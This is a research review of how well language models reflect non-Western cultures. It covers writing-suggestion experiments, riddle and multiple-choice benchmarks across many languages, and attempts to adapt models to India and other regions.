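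*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment at Cornell University on how a model changes what people write. The researchers recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words: three about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o that they could accept by pressing a key. The others wrote unaided.

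GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. The first celebrity it suggested to Indian participants never matched the one they chose. The model switched to Indian suggestions once the text included some Indian context, just as naming a country improves survey answers. But an autocomplete tool makes its first suggestion before the writer has typed that context.

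To measure how alike the texts were, the researchers used software that turns each one into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. They compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic using cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. The average score was 0.48 for people who wrote unaided and 0.54 for those who had suggestions.

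That figure does not show which group moved. The suggestions also made texts within each group more alike, so both groups may have drifted towards the model's phrasing. The researchers therefore compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones. Suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian writing. Indian writing shifted more, as expected, but both shifts were small.

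AI suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, and not only in topic. A program trained to tell them apart was right 90.6% of the time for unaided writing and 83.5% for assisted writing. For leave requests, which did not call for mentions of dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Grammar corrections do not seem to explain this, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount for Indian and American writers.

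The loss is clearer in examples from the texts. One Indian participant, writing unaided about Diwali, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. An assisted text about Diwali also mentioned lamps, but had more about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". An unaided account of biryani specified the Malabar style, nutmeg and a date chutney, while an assisted one described its "rich flavors and spices". Both assisted texts are accurate, but a reader would learn less about India from them. The evidence that people changed their actual favourites is weak. Sushi appeared in three assisted Indian texts and no unaided ones, while Christmas rose only from 12.5% to 13.9%.

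With suggestions, Indians took 35% less time per text (180 seconds instead of 278) and Americans 30% less (161 instead of 232), but the difference between these savings was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract reports greater efficiency gains for Americans because it uses a different measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted a larger share of suggestions (25% against 19%), which would tend to lower their score on this measure however much each suggestion helped. Indians also altered at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. This is a more direct sign of extra effort, but the gap is narrow.

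The experiment was also small, and its statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. The similarity score for unaided writing is an average over 2,784 pairs of texts. The tests treat these pairs as independent, although only 53 people wrote the texts. The Indian participants were mostly graduates who do online work in English. They are probably more familiar with American culture than most Indians, so the experiment could understate the effect on other Indians. Agarwal and colleagues warn that treating India as one culture may contribute to the erasure they describe. Agarwal and Vashistha, with two other colleagues, have since combined value surveys with a writing study to test models built in India.

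Telling a model which culture to write from may do little to change its prose, even if the same instruction works well on a questionnaire. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, write 270 introductions to research articles in the role of a British or a Chinese academic. A simple classifier could identify the assigned nationality from the model's internal activity with 96.8% accuracy. But the full texts showed no significant differences between the nationalities in features such as hedging, where earlier research had found that English and Chinese academic writing differ. A larger model might respond more strongly to the instruction.

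## How much do current models know about life outside the West, and is the gap shrinking?

Testing what a model knows about a place is easier than testing what it values, because local people can say whether an answer is right. But most tests in other languages are translations of English ones, so a high score in Yoruba may show only that a model can answer American exam questions in Yoruba. On one such test, whose languages include Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 93.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*. On riddles that native speakers wrote in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, the same model scored no more than 22%.

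### Riddles from 62 communities

The riddles come from *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). Over six months, 167 native speakers wrote 6,191 of them for 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country, such as Spanish in Cuba. The communities cover 51 languages and 45 countries. The target was 100 riddles per community, with ten on each of eight shared topics, from politics to everyday life, and ten on each of two topics that the writers chose. The Japanese writers, for example, chose public bath etiquette.

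One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so "9/11" means 9 November, which they call *Schicksalstag*, the day of fate. One model answered with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and another with the Reichstag fire of 1933. Unlike a direct question about what Germans call 9 November, the riddle tests whether a model can work out which fact the clue refers to, as well as whether it knows that fact.

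Nguyen and colleagues tested 28 configurations (models with particular settings, such as extra reasoning). Each answered 6,090 riddles once, with an English prompt that named the country and the topic. Native speakers then labelled 68,067 different answers. Because models often gave the same answer, these labels covered 59% of all 170,520 responses. Simple rules scored exact matches, blanks and admissions of ignorance, and two language models judged most of the rest. The human labels mattered because a program that accepted only the riddle writer's own answer would have missed about 47% of the correct responses.

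Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest at 79.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning switched on, at 66.0%. The best model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 63.8%. Most of the others scored below 40%, and models with 8 billion weights or fewer, which are the cheapest to run, scored 10.4% at most.

The averages hide some very low scores. Models averaged only 4–14% on riddles from each of eight communities: Swahili speakers in Kenya, speakers of Afaan Oromo, Luganda, Yoruba, Sudanese Arabic and Lumasaba, and speakers of two Indonesian languages, Buginese and Mongondow. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged just 43% and 39% across the eight. No configuration scored above 22% in Lumasaba or Mongondow, whereas the median model solved 73% of the riddles from the United States.

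Scores broadly rise with the amount of text online in a language. Average accuracy was 37.0% for languages with at least 10 million pages in Common Crawl and 12.7% for those with fewer than 10,000. But the eight hardest communities included Swahili, which has a moderate number of pages, and Sudanese Arabic, which shares a very large written language with other Arab countries.

### What a low score on the riddles means

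Most communities had only one or two writers, so a community's score depends heavily on how hard those writers made their riddles. For example, models averaged 46.3% on riddles from Chinese speakers in Singapore and 28.5% on those in simplified Chinese from China. The models are unlikely to know so much less about China, and the writers there may have set harder riddles.

The riddle writers' methods could add to such differences. Of the 76 contributors who answered a survey, 46% said they had tried riddles on AI tools to judge the difficulty. A writer who kept only riddles that a chatbot failed to solve would produce lower model scores than one who never checked. At least one other native speaker confirmed that each riddle was solvable, but this does not show how many people in the community could solve it. Nguyen and colleagues do cite a separate test of traditional Bangla riddles, in which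 people scored 83% and the best model about 56%.

These limits make the exact ranking of communities unreliable. The broad pattern is more reliable, because six of the eight hardest communities use languages with little text online, and largely the same languages and communities were hard for different models.

Models also rarely followed the prompt's instruction to answer "I don't know" when they lacked the answer. They did so in only 0.8% of the responses scored by rules or people, and another 24.2% of those responses were invented or irrelevant.

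A model can have relevant local knowledge and still answer wrongly. One Kenyan riddle asks for the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway. The answer is the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models named the railway itself. They had made the local connection but overlooked the word "home". The answer to a riddle in Konkani, an Indian language, was *bebinca*, a layered Christmas pudding from Goa. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave a related but too general answer, *kuswar*, the platter of Christmas sweets that includes bebinca.

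### How much of the gap is language?

A model could fail a Lumasaba riddle because it knows little about the community or because it reads Lumasaba badly. To separate the two, Nguyen and colleagues gave five models English translations of riddles from five of the hardest communities, after removing those that gave away the answer. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 32.4%. The same models scored about 69% in communities with high-resource languages, so the share of the gap that translation closed was:

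(32.4 − 22.1) ÷ (69 − 22.1) = 10.3 ÷ 46.9 ≈ 0.22

That is about a fifth. Scores rose 14–18 points on Buginese, Lumasaba and Yoruba riddles, with no detectable gain on Sudanese Arabic ones. The estimate is rough because some clues are lost in translation, which would make the English versions harder than the originals. But no native speaker reviewed the English answers, and the two judging models tend to score the strongest models too generously.

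SEA-LION, a model adapted for Southeast Asia, scored 5.5 points higher overall than the comparable Qwen model, but its gain was not significantly larger in Southeast Asia than elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of what models lack is content from the communities themselves.

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, June 2026) concludes, more hopefully, that poor results in a local language often hide cultural knowledge that the model has. Its argument starts from the problem that raw scores don't separate cultural knowledge from skill in the language. If a model answers questions about Nepal slightly better in English than in Nepali, it may have learned more about Nepal from English text, or it may have learned more from Nepali text but read Nepali so badly that it loses the advantage.

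To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues tested about 80 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, in English and 13 other languages. The culture-specific questions came from local exams and similar sources, while the culture-agnostic ones needed no local knowledge.

The two sets are not equally hard, so they converted the scores into estimates of ability with a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers correctly depends only on its ability minus the question's difficulty:

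P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each model gets a separate ability for each set of questions in each language, and three gaps follow:

LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-specific questions

GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-agnostic questions

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

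GlobalGap measures how much worse a model works in the local language when culture is irrelevant. Subtracting it from LocalGap is meant to leave only the effect of language on access to cultural knowledge. For Telugu and Nepali, the two languages in the study with the least digital text, LocalGap averaged −0.27 and GlobalGap −1.22:

KnowledgeGap = −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95

To put these gaps in percentages, suppose a model answers both kinds of question correctly 70% of the time in English. Switching to Telugu or Nepali would lower its accuracy to about 41% on culture-agnostic questions, but only to about 64% on questions about the local culture.

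GlobalGap was never positive, so English always had the advantage on general questions. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Even without any correction, models answered culture-specific questions better in French and Chinese than in English. The same was true in most languages for the four leading commercial models in the study, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These four models read other languages well enough that comprehension problems hid little of their cultural knowledge.

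The method may overstate KnowledgeGap because it assumes that translating a question does not change its difficulty. The culture-agnostic questions were translated from English and the culture-specific ones from the local language. If translation makes any question slightly harder, the culture-agnostic set will be harder in Telugu and the culture-specific set harder in English. Both effects raise KnowledgeGap, even if a model has no better access to cultural knowledge in Telugu. Native speakers discarded poor translations, which should reduce the problem, but it may still account for some of the 0.95.

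### Do the two studies conflict?

The riddle and KnowledgeGap results are compatible because they measure different things. The riddles measure how many questions a model gets right, while KnowledgeGap measures which language gives better access to what the model has learned. The difference between languages can be large even when the model has learned very little.

The riddles can illustrate this. On the scale that Zhang and colleagues use, a rise from 22.1% to 32.4% after translation corresponds to a LocalGap of roughly −0.52. Nobody has measured GlobalGap for these five communities. If it were −1.22, as in Telugu and Nepali, KnowledgeGap would be:

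−0.52 − (−1.22) = 0.70

That would count as a clear local-language advantage, although the models still failed two-thirds of the riddles in English.

The studies also cover different places. *The Masked Advantage* covers 13 languages, including Chinese, French, Arabic and Hindi but not Lumasaba or Mongondow, and all 13 have existing sets of local questions. The study also dropped any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, when guessing among four options gives 25%. This was sensible, since a difference in access can't be measured when a model is close to guessing, but it removes the cases in which knowledge is most likely to be absent. The multiple-choice format can also raise scores, because a model may recognise an answer that it could not produce.

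The disagreement is therefore about how far each result extends. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better language skills could let models use knowledge they largely already have. This is plausible for Hindi or Polish. For Lumasaba, the closest available test of this idea is translation, and most of the gap remained after it.

### Recognising an answer and giving one

A third study, *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026), scores fluency separately from cultural knowledge. About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. The researchers used community sources to write 296 questions on subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five lobes. Eight models chose an answer to every question from four options. They also had to explain the answers to a sample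 of 59 questions in two to four sentences each, without seeing the options.

A native-speaking linguist gave the explanations separate scores from 0 to 2 for cultural accuracy, richness, language quality and fit to the situation. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote fluent explanations that were almost always culturally wrong, scoring between 1.74 and 2.00 for language but only 0.06 to 0.10 for cultural accuracy.

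The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the right option 97.2% of the time on the 59 sampled questions but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%. The wrong options may have been too easy to dismiss. For example, one question is about a proverb on sharing resources first with the extended family and then with the nuclear family. One of the wrong options is that people must divide everything into equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which a model could reject without knowing anything about Igbo families.

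For six of the eight models, cultural accuracy did not differ significantly between English and Igbo prompts, so their gaps in cultural knowledge were not just a problem of reading or writing Igbo. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in Igbo, scoring 0.78 for accuracy, compared with 0.24 in English. Zhang and colleagues describe this pattern, which appeared here in the only model with enough cultural knowledge to show it clearly.

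These results come from a small sample and a single rater, who may have been unusually strict. The rater gave every answer the same score for richness as for accuracy, so the two scores are not separate evidence. Most of the models are small or dated, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is well behind the Gemini model that scored highest on the riddles.

The study also found that automatic grading can be unreliable. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the other models' explanations, its language scores matched the linguist's 91% of the time. On cultural accuracy the two barely agreed, and Gemini's scores were much too high. Automatic judges did better on the riddles, where they could compare a short answer with the writer's own.

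*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), a larger competition, found a similar difference between choosing an answer and giving one. In it, 62 teams submitted systems that answered questions about everyday life, such as the most common snack for schoolchildren or the usual time for dinner. The questions came from an extended version of BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark that now covers 33 pairings of language and place. For each new pairing, five local people supplied answers without using search engines or AI.

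The organisers also ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a simple prompt. On the new datasets it averaged 92.7% when it could choose among four options and 59.5% when it had to write a short answer. Part of the difference comes from strict scoring, which required a written answer to match one that local people had given, apart from grammatical endings and accents. When one team asked people to check its system's Persian answers, they rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer did.

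The short answers also allow a comparison between languages, because the organisers asked about most places in English as well.

| Place and local language | GPT-4.1 in the local language | GPT-4.1 in English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt, Egyptian Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
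| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Morocco, Moroccan Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |

GPT-4.1 did better in French, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic than in English, and worse in the other four languages. The difference between the highest and lowest scores in the table is 47 points in the local languages and 24 in English. Language therefore seems to account for a good part of the spread for these places, but the model matched Moroccans' answers much less often than French people's even when both sets of questions were in English. The Irish and Basque results show that poor performance in a small language also occurs in Western countries.

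### Scores across generations of models

Measuring progress requires a test that stays the same while models change, but developers may train on a public test, deliberately or not. On the original BLEnD questions, two teams achieved perfect scores for China, and some systems came close for Ethiopia and Algeria. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that newer models had seen the questions, so they based their main results on the new datasets. On those, the best team on short answers used a newer model, GPT-5.2, with retrieved documents and averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. Strict scoring may hide some improvement, but this result doesn't suggest rapid progress.

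*Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday physical knowledge, such as how to prepare a local dish or use a household object. It covers 116 language varieties and was built by 335 researchers from 65 countries, who mostly wrote the questions directly in their own languages. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. In October 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.7%. Gemini 3 Pro has since scored 93.4%, with about a fifth fewer errors, according to LLM Stats' *Global PIQA*.

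A high average again hides regional differences. In the original tests, the best result was 95.6% for Western European languages and 80.2% for languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Two-option questions make this gap look smaller than it is. If a model guesses whenever it lacks the answer, a score of 80.2% means it had the answer to about 60% of the questions, and 95.6% means about 91%. The later overall score, 93.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, does not show whether the African figure has risen, and it leaves little room for the average to measure further progress.

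Models have improved greatly in African languages on Sahara, a leaderboard from the University of British Columbia's NLP group. GPT-4.1 scored 36.0 and GPT-5 scored 50.0, while Google's models rose from 51.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 55.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. But newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 fell to 48.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.1, below Claude Sonnet 4's 40.8.

The overall Sahara score is the average of four component scores. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, two of these rose by about 25 and 31 points, while the other two rose by only about 0.1. GPT-5 still scored 11.1 on one of those two. Sahara also measures how well models handle African languages, which is different from how much they know about African life.

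The most ambitious test for India comes from a developer. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Kannada and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The company worked with 261 Indian experts, including a dictionary editor, a chess grandmaster and a scholar of Odishan temples, who wrote the questions and listed the points that a good answer to each should include or avoid. A model checks each answer against its list. The list gives the model more guidance than a general instruction to judge cultural accuracy, but it does not remove the risk that the Igbo study found.

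OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly on Indian languages over time but still have substantial room to improve. The size of that improvement is hard to interpret because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed. Suppose an old and a new model can each answer half of a large set of questions, but not the same half. If a developer keeps only the questions the old model got wrong, the old model scores 0% and the new one may score 50%, even though they did equally well on the full set. OpenAI filtered the questions using several models, including GPT-4o and, in part, GPT-5. It acknowledges that this could distort GPT-5's relative performance and put its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models.

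Models have improved most clearly at handling widely written languages and at choosing the right answer from a list. The leading models often answer questions about China, France or Japan better in the local language than in English, and their scores on translated exams are now too close to tell the models apart. Progress is slower or harder to see when a model has to supply the answer itself. In African languages, models have improved a great deal on some tasks and almost not at all on others.

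Nobody can yet say whether the gap is shrinking for the smallest communities, because CulturalRiddles is the first broad test to include several of them and has no earlier scores. Nguyen and colleagues also turned riddles into 53 crosswords, which give a solver the length of each answer and some shared letters. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model they tried, placed 88.3% of the answers correctly. That suggests newer models have improved in general, but the figure is an average over puzzles from many communities, and a score of only 20% on one community's puzzle would have lowered it by little more than one percentage point.

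## Can a single round of adaptation close the gap?

A developer who wants an existing model to suit users in India can write a better prompt, ask it questions in Hindi, train it further or let it search the web. Researchers have tested all four. Each helps in some cases, but none has reliably closed the gap, and some attempts have made the answers worse.

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tried the first three on twelve models. Six were Indian: Sarvam-M, with 24 billion parameters, and five smaller ones. The other six were GPT-4o and five general-purpose open models, three of which had been used to build Indian ones. The researchers tested the models on values and everyday practices, then had people in India write with some of them.

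### Measuring which country a model leans towards

To test values, they used 94 questions that Indians and Americans answer differently, taken from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, an international opinion poll. One asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. For each option, they calculated how likely the model was to choose it and compared that probability with the shares of Indians and Americans who chose it. They had to leave out GPT-4o because they could not obtain the raw output scores needed for the calculation.

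The comparison uses a similarity score, Sim, which is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of percentages are. Sim is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they have no overlap. The Cultural Alignment Differential (CAD) is the difference between two such scores:

CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

A positive CAD means that the model's answers are closer to Indian opinion, and a negative one that they are closer to American opinion. But a model has less room to lean either way when Indians and Americans nearly agree. The normalised version, nCAD, allows for this:

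nCAD = CAD ÷ (1 − Sim(India, US))

The denominator is the distance between the two countries' answers. It is also the largest CAD possible, because a model's distance from India cannot exceed its distance from the US plus the distance between the two countries. So nCAD always lies between −1 and +1, and a model that reproduced American opinion exactly would score −1.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that on one question the similarity between Indian and American answers is 0.5, and that a model scores 0.45 for similarity to India and 0.60 for similarity to the US. Then:

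CAD = 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15

nCAD = −0.15 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = −0.30

The model is 30% of the way from neutral to the American extreme. If the two countries' similarity were only 0.2, the same CAD would give an nCAD of about −0.19, a weaker lean.

With the questions in English and no mention of India, no model leaned significantly towards Indian opinion. The global models leaned towards American opinion, and so did three of the Indian ones, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda. The other three Indian models were close to neutral. Sarvam-M's average nCAD was −0.22. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, it gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. By comparison, 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose that answer, while 30% of Indians chose "very good".

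### A better prompt

Instructing the models to answer as an average person in India raised nCAD by only 0.02 on average. Agarwal and colleagues also tested factual knowledge with 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs from CulturalBench, a benchmark that people with expertise in each culture had checked. The instruction improved no model's accuracy by more than about three percentage points, and GPT-4o stayed at 85%.

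Newer and larger models respond more to such instructions, but the wording matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) tested four models on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, for 13 combinations of country and language. It measured the gap between the model's answer and the distribution of human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4, the gap was about 0.34 when the prompt didn't mention a country. Telling the model that the user came from the country reduced the gap by 0.007, and telling it to answer as a person from there reduced it by 0.031. Asking it to predict how such a person would answer reduced the gap most, by 0.073, or about a fifth. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, each of the three prompts reduced the gap by about 0.02.

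These figures understate what the models can do, because each model had to give a single answer. Naming the country helped much more when Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages instead.

For a developer, though, the smallest of the three effects may matter most. A tutoring app would normally tell the model where its user lives, but would have no reason to ask for a forecast of public opinion. So a model may be able to predict what Egyptians think but not use that knowledge when helping an Egyptian. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should. There is a case for not changing an answer about values to suit the user's nationality, but that case does not extend to facts or etiquette.

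Prompts work much better when they contain the missing fact. NormAd, another benchmark in *Fluent but Foreign*, describes social situations and asks whether someone behaved acceptably. In one, Emily is at a friend's house in India and passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians would find disrespectful. When the prompt named only the country, GPT-4o judged 53% of the Indian situations correctly. Adding a relevant value, such as hygiene in dining, raised this to 61%, and spelling out the rule raised it to 78%. Sarvam-M's score rose from 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, to 64%.

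But someone has to supply the rule, and a few scattered facts may not be enough. *CultureScope* (2025) reports that incomplete cultural information in a prompt can lower a model's performance, and that models differ in how much information they need to improve.

Naming a culture in the prompt can also make answers worse. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that doing so made them more uniform and more stereotypical. Even in Tao and colleagues' simple surveys, country prompts made the answers fit some countries less well.

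### Asking in the local language

When Agarwal and colleagues put the opinion questions and the instructions in Hindi, nCAD rose by 0.06 on average. Two Indian models, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, now leaned significantly towards India, though only by 0.07 and 0.04.

Hindi had the opposite effect on factual knowledge. All twelve models answered fewer of the questions about Indian customs correctly when asked in Hindi. GPT-4o fell from 85% to 64%, and Sarvam-M from 79% to 55%, even though its developers had trained it on Hindi and nine other Indian languages. GPT-4o translated the questions, and translation errors may explain part of the drop.

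The pattern extends beyond Hindi. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Nearly all of them, including models specialised in Arabic, matched local values less well in the local language than in English. The cause could be weak language skills or weak cultural understanding, which the test could not distinguish. In the experiments by Wedgwood and colleagues, changing the language without naming a country worsened the fit for three of the four models.

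A developer who has to choose should probably ask in English and name the culture rather than ask in the local language without naming it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge* compared the two approaches and found a gap that was generally wider in smaller models. Languages that models already handle well, such as French and Japanese, can be exceptions.

### Further training on Indian languages

Four of the Indian models were adapted from known models in the global group, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The first two columns of figures show accuracy on CulturalBench questions about each country, and the last two show average similarity to each country's opinions in the Pew survey.

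| Global model → Indian model | Indian questions | American questions | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.87 | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |

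On the Indian questions, only Aryabhatta improved on its starting point. The changes for Sarvam-M and Aryabhatta are two or three points, or about one question on a 46-question test. They are statistically significant in Agarwal and colleagues' analysis only because each model answered every question 120 times and the significance test treats the repeats as separate evidence. The safer conclusion is that training on Indian languages added little or no knowledge of Indian customs.

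The etiquette test shows a larger loss. When the prompt named only the country, Mistral judged 61% of the Indian situations correctly and Sarvam-M 35%. In one situation, Emily passes the salt with her left hand. Mistral recognised that she should not have, but Sarvam-M did not. The test had only 29 Indian situations, but a difference of seven or eight is harder to attribute to chance.

The comparison is not strictly before and after, however, because Indian developers often start from a raw model, while the study used versions the original developer had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers argue that this training adds no facts, but it could still make a model better at picking an option from a list.

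The Indian models look better on the opinion figures than on nCAD. All four were closer to Indian opinion than the models they came from were. They were also closer to American opinion, so their lean towards one country over the other changed less than their overall fit. This may be because they spread their answers more evenly across the options. A model that gives every option the same probability will resemble most populations fairly well without reflecting any of them. Airavata and Gajendra also scored close to chance on the etiquette test, so their neutrality may reflect poor understanding of the questions more than a balance between two cultures.

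The study's most striking claim, that an average American is a better guide to Indian values than any of the Indian models, holds on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is noisy, but not in the Pew data. There, the average similarity between Indians and Americans was 0.48, and four of the six Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than that.

The training data probably explain the poor results. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra relied on English instructions machine-translated into Hindi or other Indian languages, with only a little original Hindi text, such as 6,000 how-to articles. Such translations teach a model Hindi but little about India. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang and colleagues examined five models, each adapted to a single language. The Greek and Polish models seemed to have gained cultural knowledge, but the Persian and Arabic models had not. SEA-LION's advantage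 on riddles was no larger in Southeast Asia than elsewhere.

Local text can make a difference when there is enough of it. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a benchmark of 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 languages. On the French questions, a small French-oriented model scored 13.1%, while a general multilingual model of the same size scored 3.6%. The two models differ in other ways, and few languages have as much text as French, so this is only a hint of what a regional model trained on enough local text could do.

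### Writing with an Indian model

Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the 2024 Cornell writing experiment with an Indian model, Sarvam-M. The 115 participants, all Indian, had the same four writing tasks. One group wrote unaided, one had suggestions from GPT-4o, and one had suggestions from Sarvam-M. A fourth group also had suggestions from Sarvam-M, but with a prompt stating that it was assisting an Indian user.

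Without that instruction, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian, such as pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It did better on festivals, usually suggesting Diwali. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, it suggested a barbecue, which is how many Americans celebrate their own Independence Day.

With the instruction, every first suggestion was Indian, which may be enough for a lesson plan that needs a familiar dish. But the descriptions were still vague and rather exotic, with "spices that tell a story" and "contentment in every bite". On the 0-to-1 scale of similarity to unaided Indian essays, the average was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M alone and 0.578 with Sarvam-M and the instruction. Sarvam-M's advantage over GPT-4o was statistically significant but very small, both with and without the instruction.

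The groups had only 24 to 36 people each, and the study covers one non-Western country. Most of the models it tested are small and date from 2023 to 2025. Its results are strong evidence that a developer cannot assume a model suits India because it writes good Hindi. They provide much less evidence about what a large model trained from the start on text written by Indians could do, since no such model was available to test.

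### Training on cultural material

Some methods go beyond language and train a model on culture directly, and their developers report clear gains. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds components to Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, that separate the task in a sentence from overt cultural markers, such as idioms and titles, and from subtler cues like tone. Training makes the model's internal representations of sentences more similar within a culture and less similar across cultures. Specialised sub-networks combine the results into a cultural profile. The model then drafts an answer, infers a second profile from the draft, and tries again if the two profiles differ too much.

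On CultureAtlas, a set of true and false statements about customs around the world, CALM scored 89.1% on F1, a measure that balances missed items against false alarms. The best of the older open models in the comparison scored 73.7%, and GPT-4 scored 93.1%. Removing the component that builds the cultural profile lowered CALM's score to 80.1%, so the design seems to contribute. Model size also matters, since the same method scored 76.8% when used with the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3.

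It is less certain whether these gains would satisfy local people. CALM's four benchmarks consist of the labelled statements, answers generated by other language models, sentences about stereotypes (some written by AI), and social media posts that people in five countries had judged for hate speech. The posts come closest to a test by the communities concerned. CALM's answers matched the human judgements of these posts 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for GPT-4, and it did almost as well for South Africa and Singapore as for Britain. This is a real success, but the task was recognising hate speech in English, and CALM had trained on examples from the benchmark. The self-check also compares an answer with the model's own profile of a culture, so it cannot catch a mistake in the profile.

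Training on survey answers also raises scores, but it has a drawback. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then gave the models details such as age, sex and education for other people in the same survey, and had the models answer as those people. Agreement with the people's real answers rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

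But training made the models distinguish less between people from different countries. The researchers measured how much answers differed between people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and less than 11 afterwards. Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8% of people had said "Trust somewhat".

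An invented example shows how a model can gain accuracy by ignoring differences. Suppose 60% of people answer A and 40% answer B, and nothing in their descriptions reveals which. A model that always says A is right 60% of the time. A model that says A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time reproduces the true split, but is right less often:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Training that rewards matching individual answers will therefore favour the first model. This can disadvantage people outside the majority. For one Nigerian persona, agreement fell in every model family, in the worst case from 51.5 to 37.6.

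Results on questions from local people are mixed. *The Culture Funnel* describes two experiments with Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. In one, the researchers selected the culturally relevant 15% of a general training set and further trained the finished model on it. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on NormAd but fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, whose answers come from local people. It also fell by 5 points on mathematics, an example of the forgetting that further training can cause.

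In the other experiment, they kept the whole training set but labelled each example with details such as its topic, region and type of cultural content. Training on the labelled data gave a NormAd score 8 points higher than training on the same data without labels, with no loss in mathematics. The BLEnD score was still 1 point lower. The labels seem to have helped the model apply what it had learned about social norms, but they could not add facts about breakfast or school snacks that the data did not contain.

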